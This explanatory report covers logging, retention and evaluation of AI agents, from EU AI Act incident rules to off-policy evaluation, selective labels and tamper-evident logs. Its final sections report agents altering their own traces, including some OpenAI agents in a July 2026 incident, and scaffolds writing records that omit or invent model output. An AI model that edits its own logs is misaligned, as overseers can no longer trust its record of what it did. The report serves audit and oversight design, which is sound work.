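A serious incident under the Act can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report an incident after they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

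Article 73 also protects the system itself as evidence. During an investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. Even a well-meant repair on the first day could remove the behaviour that investigators want to reproduce in a re-run. The rule doesn't prevent changes once the provider has told the authorities, so the authorities would have to ask quickly for a preserved copy.

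### Later dates and unfinished standards

Most of these duties have yet to take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed a group of rules that includes Articles 12, 19 and 26. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

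A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a loan model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duties for years without significantly changing its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives companies some reason to launch early and avoid redesigning, although agents may change too often to benefit for long.

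artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the incident rule as applying from 2 August 2026. However, the postponement also covers the section that defines which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty seems to have little practical effect until that section applies. The guidance is late as well. The Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025, and a final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the process in 2026. Providers will also get guidance and a voluntary template for their monitoring plans, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

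Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail that Article 12 omits. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft. A European companion, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. According to the German engineering association VDE, the companion covers how to choose which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring, and special provisions for remote biometric identification. Whether these standards make providers record the facts behind individual decisions will probably matter more than the six-month minimum.

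### Data protection and the OpenAI preservation order

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what an operator may keep. Its data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Another principle forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase data about them.

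These rules conflict with logging less often than it may seem. The right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish or defend a legal claim. A bank that the AI Act requires to keep loan logs for six months, for example, would have a clear reason to refuse to erase one during that time. The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, which they can hardly do without records.

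The airline has a weaker case for keeping records because the Act probably doesn't require it to log the refund agent. It can justify keeping a record of the payment and the facts behind it while a passenger could still dispute the refund. It would struggle to justify keeping every word indefinitely in case someone has a question later. This is a real objection to the view that operators should keep complete inputs and outputs.

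A court can also override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and the publishers in the case worried that OpenAI was deleting chats that might show its models reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to erase or that privacy laws might require it to. OpenAI said publicly that the order covered most ChatGPT users and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements.

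OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already set aside. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The episode is good evidence for keeping fewer records. A court can order an operator to keep chats it had promised to delete after 30 days, so users are better protected if the chats are never stored. But the publishers' worry was also reasonable, because routine deletion can destroy the only evidence one side has in a dispute. An operator that can isolate a random sample, or the records of particular accounts, has a better chance of persuading a court that it doesn't need to preserve everything.

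### A required evaluation with missing data

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools but does not ensure that the data needed for those audits exist. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use these tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

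For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number assessed. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 25% of women, the ratio for women is 25/40, or 0.625. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no passing mark, although US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

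Calculating the ratios requires knowing each candidate's sex and ethnicity, which candidates can usually decline to give. The city's rules leave out candidates whose sex or ethnicity is unknown and require the summary to state how many there were. The city's guidance doesn't let auditors infer missing ethnicities from names or addresses. If an employer has too little historical data, the auditor can use test data and explain where it came from. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit based on several employers' data.

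Leaving out applicants whose sex is unknown can change an audit's result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and only half state their sex. Among those who do, the tool selects 90 of 300 men and 60 of 200 women. Both rates are 30%, so their ratio is 1.0. Suppose also that the other half consists of 250 men, of whom the tool selects 100, and 250 women, of whom it selects 50. Across all applicants, the tool selects 190 of 550 men and 110 of 450 women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.71. The published audit would show no disparity, and the only sign of a possible problem would be its count of 500 applicants whose sex is unknown.

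Compliance appears to have been poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. The rules mainly cover tools whose output replaces or outweighs human judgement, and an outsider can't tell whether a tool's output does so without records of how recruiters used the scores.

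New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reached a similar conclusion about enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Their count is better evidence of how well the department checks companies than the student survey is, but it is also a count of potential violations.

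The EU's amended AI Act lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data isn't enough. They must not let other parties access the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect candidates, but they seem to make it difficult to give the data to the kind of independent auditor New York requires. A company could delete the individual entries but keep the counts for each group. An auditor could then recompute the ratios, but couldn't check whether the company had put people in the right groups.

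### Compromises between keeping and deleting

One option is to keep records for the initial period that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends, and longer for investigations and high-stakes uses. Those uses could include helping with financial decisions, making purchases from a user's account or reading material about weapons. This is probably the best single compromise, because it concentrates the loss of privacy on the cases that most need evidence. But it depends on somebody noticing the problem before the initial period ends.

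Keeping only the conversations that software flags as risky distorts any rates the operator later calculates. If an airline does this, improper refunds will look more common than they are, and the kinds the software misses will not appear at all. The airline can fix much of this by also keeping a random sample of the unflagged conversations. With a 5% sample, each improper refund found in it represents about 20 among all the unflagged conversations. The sample exposes far fewer people than a complete archive would, although it will often miss the particular transcript a passenger needs.

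Public incident reports can be redacted while investigators get fuller access. Most readers need to know what went wrong and don't need a passenger's medical history, but an investigator may need the exact words for a re-run. This works only if the full text still exists when the investigator asks. An operator therefore needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as it receives a complaint, before it knows whether the complaint is serious.

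Kirgis and colleagues suggest gated access for evaluation logs that are too sensitive to publish. Such access could extend the same idea to evaluators. An evaluator might run a scanner over the transcripts on the airline's own computers and take away only the counts. The airline would still have to let the evaluator read a sample of transcripts to validate the scanner. It should also withhold very small counts, since "one refund for a stroke on the Tuesday flight" would identify the passenger almost as well as her name.

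## What logged decisions show about a system that was not deployed

Evaluators can estimate how a new system would have performed from an old system's decisions, using the same arithmetic that lets a random sample represent a whole archive. Suppose the refund agent settles some requests itself and sends the rest to a human, and a manager wants to know what would happen if every request went to a human. The airline could try this for a month, which would take considerable staff time, or it could try to estimate the result from last month's log.

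Researchers disagree about how far logs can replace live trials. Companies that select advertisements often evaluate new systems from logs, because this lets them compare many candidates without showing any of them to a customer. Gonuguntla (2026) argues in *The Replay Gap* that evaluators need live runs when they change the model inside an agent, because the new model soon departs from the steps the old one took. Some of this disagreement reflects the difference in tasks, since logs work fairly well when the old system made a single choice among a few options, partly at random, and much worse for long runs of free text.

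### The missing outcome

A log records only the result of the action the system took, so the results of the alternatives are unknown. If a human settled a request, for example, the log doesn't show whether the agent would have settled it too. Running a new model on the old request shows what the model would decide, but not how the customer would have reacted.

The success rate among the cases the agent sent to a human is a poor guide to what would happen if every case went to a human, because the agent chose which cases to send. If it mostly sent hard ones, that rate will be lower than the human staff would achieve across all customers.

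Inverse probability weighting corrects for this. Let *x* be the facts of a case, *a* the action that the old system took, and *r* the outcome, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let *p* be the logging probability, which is the probability with which the old system chose that action, stored with the decision. Finally, let π(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the new system would choose the same action in the same case. The estimate of the new system's success rate over *n* logged cases is

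(1/*n*) × Σ *r* × π(*a* | *x*) / *p*

In each case, the old system chooses action *a* with probability *p*, which adds *r* × π(*a* | *x*) / *p* to the sum. Multiplying that contribution by *p* leaves *r* × π(*a* | *x*). Adding this up over every possible action gives the new system's expected outcome in that case, so the estimate is right on average.

### A worked example

Suppose the log covers 1,000 refund requests, half of them simple and half hard. The agent sends each simple request to a human with probability 0.1 and each hard one with probability 0.9. Human staff succeed in 90% of simple cases and 50% of hard ones.

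| | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 |
| Logging probability of sending | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sent to a human | 50 | 450 |
| Successes among those sent | 45 | 225 |
| Weight of each case sent | 10 | 1.11 |
| Weighted successes | 450 | 250 |

The raw success rate is 270 out of 500, or 0.54. The new policy is "always send", so π is 1 for every case that the agent sent and 0 for every case that it kept. The weighted estimate is (45/0.1 + 225/0.9)/1,000 = 0.70. This equals the true value, since half the cases would succeed at a rate of 0.9 and half at a rate of 0.5. A manager who relied on the raw rate would have underestimated the policy's success rate by 16 percentage points.

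The table uses expected numbers, which would vary by chance in a real log. Each simple case sent to a human counts ten times, so the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. Analysts can cut this to about 5 points by calculating separate success rates for simple and hard cases and then averaging them. A trial that sent all 1,000 cases to a human would have a margin of under 3 points, so it would still be more precise than a log of the same size.

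### What the method needs

The estimate depends on three conditions: the log holds the correct probabilities, the old system sometimes took every action that the new one would take, and no unrecorded fact influenced both the action and the outcome.

If the airline didn't store the probabilities, an auditor can sometimes recover them. If the log labels each case as simple or hard, the auditor can see that the agent sent 50 of the 500 simple cases, a probability of 0.1. Without the labels, the auditor can see only that the agent sent half of all cases, and using 0.5 for every case gives (270/0.5)/1,000, the same misleading 0.54. *Beyond IPS* (2026) deals with an advertising system that chooses ads by a fixed rule and stores no probabilities. Its method has to assume that the same ad in the same circumstances would attract the same clicks whichever system chose it. That is reasonable for a single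 ad, but a refund depends on a whole conversation, which another agent might have conducted differently.

The second condition fails if the agent never sent a simple case. The formula then gives 225/0.9/1,000, or 0.25, because it in effect counts every simple case as a failure. From the log, we can conclude only that the success rate of "always send" is between 0.25 and 0.75. More records from the same agent would not narrow this range. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) points out that an operator can prevent the problem by keeping the probability of every action above a small minimum.

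A hidden cause is harder to notice. Suppose half of the simple requests include a receipt, and human staff settle all of these but only 80% of the others. An employee who sorts the simple requests sends staff 18% of those with a receipt and 2% of those without. If the log omits receipts and records a probability of 0.1 for every simple request, the estimate is 0.74 instead of 0.70, and the error can't be detected from the log. The estimate would be right, even without receipts in the log, if each request were stored with its own probability of 0.18 or 0.02. Software that makes the random choice itself can store these probabilities, but an employee usually can't, which is one reason old human decisions are difficult to learn from.

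### Why the method weakens for agents

An agent makes many choices in a run, and the run's weight is the product of the weights for those choices. If a new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged steps, the run gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. If it is half as likely at each step, the weight is about a millionth. A few runs can then determine the estimate, even when the log contains many.

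The ratios between real agents can be far larger. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured them on four sets of tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a simulated home. When the new agent took random actions half the time, the ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

Even a single response can be too long for the method. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) collected answers to 4,961 prompts from five configurations of language models. They tried to rank the configurations by reweighting the answers from just one, using GPT-5's scores as the standard. Their best version of the weighting ordered 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. When they instead scored fresh answers from each configuration with a cheap model calibrated against GPT-5,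 they ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

Part of the problem was that Landesberg and Narayan recomputed the probabilities after the event. One configuration was a copy of the logged one with a different random seed, so all its weights should have been close to 1. Instead they varied so much that the log gave only as much information as one 26% of its size. This is a good reason to store probabilities at the time of the decision. But correct probabilities would not have fixed the other comparisons, because only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled what the other configurations typically wrote. Landesberg and Narayan think that weighting may still work for short outputs, nearly identical systems and choices between tools, which matter a great deal to an airline because a refund is a tool call.

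A simpler approach is to assume that a model's logged performance still applies when it takes over partway through a run. Gonuguntla tested this on coding tasks by stopping agents partway, rebuilding their environment, and continuing with either the same model or a different one. After an early change of model, the agent's first action differed from the logged one in 74% to 77% of runs, compared with 6% to 35% when the model stayed the same. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps still applied. In five cases, either the prediction from the logs or the real run was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Because there were only five such cases, and the two small models solved at most 3% of tasks in their original runs, the study is much stronger evidence that agents depart from the logged steps than that predictions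 from logs are wrong about success.

### Simulators and targeted trials

Liu and colleagues train a simulator on the logged runs instead of using weights. The new agent chooses an action, the simulator produces what the agent would see next, and this repeats until the run ends. Over six comparisons, the simulator's ranking of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with their true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of five conventional methods averaged 0.48.

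These results are promising, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six comparisons covered only five versions of one agent, and the versions differed in how often they acted at random. Telling a competent agent from one that acts at random is easier than choosing between two competent agents. The uncertainty was also large, and in one comparison the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Because the study tested only rankings, an airline could not yet use the method to forecast its rate of improper refunds.

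Another option is to combine the log with a few well-chosen trials. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new system would often meet but the log rarely covers. To measure the mismatch, they take each combination of situation and action, square its share of the decisions the new system would make, and divide by its share of the data. They then add up the results, and a perfect match scores 1. In the refund example, "always send" scores 0.5²/0.05 + 0.5²/0.45, or about 5.6, mostly because the log contains few simple cases that went to a human.

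Their upper bound on the estimate's mean squared error is proportional to this score divided by the number of cases. Logging another 100 requests in the usual way would lower the bound by 9%, while sending the next 100 to a human, whether simple or hard, would lower it by 46%. A small trial can therefore improve the bound much more than the same number of ordinary requests if it records decisions that are rare in the existing log.

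Li and colleagues found that their method beat other ways of choosing trials in a grid game, a simulated moon landing and a study using driving logs from Waymo. The method assumes that there is a fixed list of possible actions and that the auditor knows how likely the new system is to take each one. It would suit decisions about whether to send a request to a human, but the tests provide little evidence about how well it would work for agents that write free text.

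### Selective labels in bail and credit

In bail and lending, the decision itself can prevent evaluators from observing the outcome they need. A court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial, and a bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Medical researchers had encountered it decades earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when only selected patients get the definitive examination.

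Weighting is of limited use here. Courts don't release defendants at random, so no log records the probability of release, and judges may respond to factors missing from the file. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which instead uses the differences between lenient and strict judges. For example, a lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a strict one 700 of a similar 1,000. The algorithm picks the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 for detention, leaving 700 people whose behaviour is on record. If fewer of these people miss court than the strict judge's 700, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate.

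The method requires the two judges to have similar cases, which is plausible where courts assign cases more or less at random. It also can't evaluate releasing anyone the lenient judge detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that if all the judges treat a certain kind of defendant the same way, comparing them provides no information about that group.

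In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce pretrial misconduct in New York City by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. They calculated both figures from past decisions, and no court had let the algorithm decide.

A later trial tested something closer to what courts do. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation, and the judge made every decision. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases, but did not significantly change the error rate.

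The researchers could compare error rates even though some outcomes were missing. A judge can err by releasing without cash bail a defendant who then misses court, or by demanding cash from one who would have turned up anyway. The records show only the first kind of error. But random assignment makes the number of defendants who would turn up without cash bail about equal in the two groups, so a group with more successful releases without cash bail must have fewer needless demands for cash. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

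The Wisconsin data also put bounds on how well the algorithm would have done alone, although it never decided a case. It would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. This doesn't directly contradict the New York estimates by Kleinberg and colleagues, in both of which the algorithm jailed no more people than the judges did. The Wisconsin tool uses a simple formula, and in the hearings where the judge didn't see its advice, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge demanded it 25% of the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that such tools have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The large gains estimated from logs have yet to appear in courtrooms, perhaps because judges often overrule the advice.

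When judges use information that isn't in the record, researchers can often estimate only a range for an undeployed system's performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate only by assuming that the record contains all relevant information and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

In credit, the range can be very wide. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 applications to the online lender LendingClub, which led to 53,367 loans, 8,644 of which defaulted, and 337,277 rejections. The default rate across all applicants would have been 2% if every rejected applicant had repaid and 89% if none had. Lenders try to narrow such ranges with reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved from the records of accepted ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026)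 notes that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. According to *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that reject inference can raise a model's accuracy over repeated retraining while its ability to identify defaulters falls sharply.

The best evidence comes from Monedo, a lender that approved some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on small loans the company made in Spain. Of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random.

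The researchers used the random group to check several ways of evaluating a scoring model. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Ignoring rejected applicants gave an estimate that was off by about 0.12, and reweighting the accepted ones was no better, at 0.13. Reweighting can't account for kinds of applicant that appear only among the rejects. A third method repeatedly guessed the outcomes of rejected applicants from existing risk scores and averaged the results. Its error was only 0.01, but its accuracy depends on how good those scores are, and the researchers could check it only because they had the random loans.

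Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple case in which a model is trained only on the successes among the people it accepts. Each round of training then favours the most extreme version of the model, because the evidence against it is never logged.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Hospital alerts raise a further difficulty because a good response can prevent the predicted event. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a health records software company, that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis.

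*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. Guessing would give 0.5. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, adds that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its positive predictions were correct. Part of the disagreement with Epic was about which records should be used to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone.

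Treatment can distort such figures whatever definition is used. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital are heading for sepsis, and a model flags 60 of them along with 140 others. If nobody acts on the alerts, the model catches 60% of cases and 30% of its alerts are correct. If staff treat everyone it flags and prevent 30 cases, the log contains only 70 cases of sepsis, 30 of which the model flagged. The same model now seems to catch 43% of cases, and only 15% of its alerts look correct. This effect may explain little of the 2021 result, but it complicates validation at any hospital that acts on its alerts.

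*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a later study, reports that the AUC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUC clearly improved, but the share of alerts that were correct remained low and results varied considerably between institutions.

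A high AUC still doesn't show that patients benefit. The septic shock review describes a study of another alert system, TREWS, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Nobody randomised how quickly clinicians responded, so a hidden cause could explain part of the difference. For example, better-staffed wards might respond faster and give better care. Randomising which alerts clinicians see would be a stronger test.

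Some treatment decisions make it impossible to learn how a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks experts to estimate the missing outcome in such neurology cases, and evaluates these patients separately from those whose outcome is certain. Including these patients is more honest than leaving them out, but the evaluation on them measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

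### Recording decisions so that others can learn from them

The easiest way for an airline to get trustworthy probabilities is to make some choices in ordinary code. For example, the scaffold could use a random number generator to send each simple request to a human with probability 0.1. It would then store that probability, the options available and the facts it used. If an employee or a payment check can override the choice, the log needs to include the final action and its probability as well as the agent's original proposal.

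The airline needs to randomise only a small share of decisions. With 1,000 requests a day, randomising 2% would produce about 600 random decisions a month. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) shows how to choose extra decisions to make a later estimate as precise as possible.

The probabilities are useless without outcomes, which often arrive after the run has ended. A customer who accepts a refusal in the chat may complain a week later, so the airline should link complaints and reversed payments to the original decision. Outcomes are sometimes available even for an option the system turned down. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* studies a trading program that can keep monitoring the market after it declines a trade. A bank may learn from a credit bureau that a rejected applicant repaid another lender, although that loan probably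 had different terms.

The ethical objection to randomising is that it treats some people in a way the operator expects to be worse for them, so that others can benefit from the data. Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved loans produced about 1,300 bad ones, compared with about 770 at the usual rate. The lender lost money, and some borrowers took on debts they couldn't manage. A random refusal could be just as harmful to an applicant who would have repaid.

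Operators can partly address this by randomising only between options that seem about equally good and that the person has no right to choose between. The airline could randomise whether a person or the agent handles a simple request, as long as both follow the same policy. It could not fairly refuse a refund at random to a passenger who qualifies for one. The Wisconsin trial followed a similar principle by varying the information the judge saw and leaving the decision to the judge. Avoiding trials also raises a moral problem, because an untested rule may harm far more people than a small experiment would.

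Randomizing decisions works least well when the stakes are high. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and harder. Random decisions about simple refunds reveal little about large or disputed ones, and no court should release a defendant it considers dangerous just to complete its data. For such decisions, evaluators will usually have to rely on differences between human decision-makers or accept a range instead of a single figure.

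## Whether the record can be believed

An auditor who judges one refund, an evaluator who counts policy breaches and an analyst who reweights old decisions all assume that the log is accurate. The scaffold usually writes the log on a server that the operator controls and that the agent may be able to access.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kirgis and colleagues base their case for log analysis on ordinary logs, which were enough to expose 25 faulty benchmark tasks. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an operator's own records can't support a claim such as "a person approved every large refund", however well the operator protects them, and that someone else therefore has to keep a record too.

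Part of the disagreement is about three easily confused properties of a record: whether it is unchanged since it was written, whether it is complete, and whether it was true when written. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $600. If an employee later edits the entry to read $60, the record has changed. If the scaffold never logged the payment, the record is incomplete. If the scaffold logged $60 when the agent paid $600, the entry is unchanged but was false from the start. Zhao and colleagues point out that financial auditors have long made a similar distinction by testing whether recorded events happened separately from whether the books include every event.

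### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, does this in three steps:

1. The system sets a fixed starting value, which serves as the "previous hash" for the first entry.
2. For each new entry, it combines the previous hash, the entry's sequence number and the entry's content, and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result.
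3. It stores that hash with the entry and uses it as the previous hash for the next one.

Here are four refunds in such a chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 to Ahmed | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | $600 to Baker | a41c | 7d09 |
| 3 | $85 to Costa | 7d09 | e652 |
| 4 | $300 to Diaz | e652 | 3bf8 |

Suppose someone changes Baker's refund to $60. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets, say, 19ce instead of 7d09, and knows something is wrong. If the editor also replaces the stored 7d09 with 19ce, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still lists 7d09 as the previous hash, so the two entries no longer match. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute entries 3 and 4 as well. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, and afterwards every link is valid. The only remaining sign is that the chain no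 longer ends in 3bf8.

Deleting the last entry is even easier. No later entry depends on Diaz's refund, so the first three entries still form a valid chain ending in e652, just as they did before the fourth refund. Deleting entry 2 or 3 would leave a visible break.

Both tricks fail if someone else holds a copy of 3bf8. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it somewhere they can't overwrite. If the airline sends out the latest 64-character hash every hour, nobody can change entries older than the last copy without being detected, but newer entries can still be changed undetected.

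The airline can also use a chain without keeping personal data forever. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content, so the system can erase the encrypted content after the retention period and an auditor can still verify the chain.

### Signatures, timestamps and outside custody

The signer of a log entry uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who rewrites the log can't produce valid signatures without the private key. But if an airline holds the key for its AI system's log, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version, so a passenger who checks the signature learns only that the airline vouches for the log.

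To get a trusted timestamp, the airline sends a hash of the entry to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time without seeing the refund details. The signature proves that the entry existed by then, so the airline can't have invented it in response to a later complaint. The airline could still timestamp two versions of the same entry and later produce whichever suits it better.

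*NovaFabric* (2026) combines signatures and timestamps with a Merkle log, which arranges hashes in a tree. An auditor can then use about 20 other hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million, without seeing the contents of the other entries.

Outside custody means that another organisation holds the latest hash or a full copy of the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this, but accepts that timestamping services or public append-only lists could do a similar job. It warns that if the operator runs the append-only log itself, outsiders still have to trust the operator. A blockchain seems unnecessary for an airline, whose auditor or insurer could hold the hash.

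| Protection | Unchanged since writing | Complete | True when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain held by the operator | Reveals partial edits, but not a full rewrite | Reveals gaps in the middle, but not at the end | No |
| Signature | Yes, against anyone without the key | No | No, but identifies who vouched for it |
| Trusted timestamp | Yes, for the stamped version | No | No, but rules out later invention |
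| Latest hash held outside | Yes, up to that hash | Reveals later deletions up to that hash | No |
| Second record by an independent component | Reveals differences | Yes, for actions that pass through that component | Often, for the same actions |

Nian and colleagues grade protection on a four-level scale:

- **Level 0, none:** anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1, append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together.
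- **Level 2, hash-chained:** changing one entry invalidates the links after it.
- **Level 3, signed:** outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system.

The scale is useful for comparing products, but it ranks logs only by how well they are protected against later changes. An airline could reach level 3 with a log that it signs itself and that omits every improper refund. The scale also doesn't account for who holds the hashes and signing keys. A passenger might reasonably trust a level 2 log whose latest hash is held by an outside auditor more than a level 3 log signed with the airline's own key.

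### Events that nobody logged, or logged falsely

Zhao and colleagues prove that no protection of the operator's own entries can show that those entries are complete. Suppose the airline's log lists two refunds above $500, both with approvals. These may be the only two, or the agent may also have paid a third without approval that the log omits. The log is identical in both cases, and its hashes and signatures verify. Any rule that reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Every large refund had approval" would be wrong in the second, so the only safe verdict is that the question is undecidable from the record.

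The claim that a system issued no refunds without approval is easier to disprove than to support. One authenticated refund without an approval disproves it, provided the approval system's own log is complete for the period. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation.

The same limit applies to entries that were false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and then made aider's scaffold write false records. In 14 runs the scaffold left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The runs demonstrate a limit that already follows from how hash chains work.

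More worryingly, they found by accident that unmodified SWE-agent, driven by GPT-5.5, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. The scaffold accepts one call per turn. When the model sends more than one, the scaffold rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Nobody intended to hide the missing calls, and the saved record still looks orderly.

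Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record outside the scaffold, at the points where it calls the model and acts on the computer. They counted anything that appeared only in the outside record as an omission and anything that appeared only in the scaffold's record as a fabrication. On the GPT-5.5 runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

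In the same runs, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the outside record exactly. So an airline that rents its model may already have a second record of what the model received and wrote, unless it has signed a zero-retention agreement.

### Why the component that acts should write the record

For refunds, the payment system is the obvious source of a second record. It can record the amount it paid when it pays, while the agent's log shows only what the agent requested and the response it received.

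The agent should not have access to that record or the key that signs it. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* that agents with access to their own logs sometimes alter them. Some of OpenAI's agents also altered records in the July 2026 incident. In *aiAuthZ*, the software that runs the agent holds no keys, so a misbehaving agent can't sign a false history.

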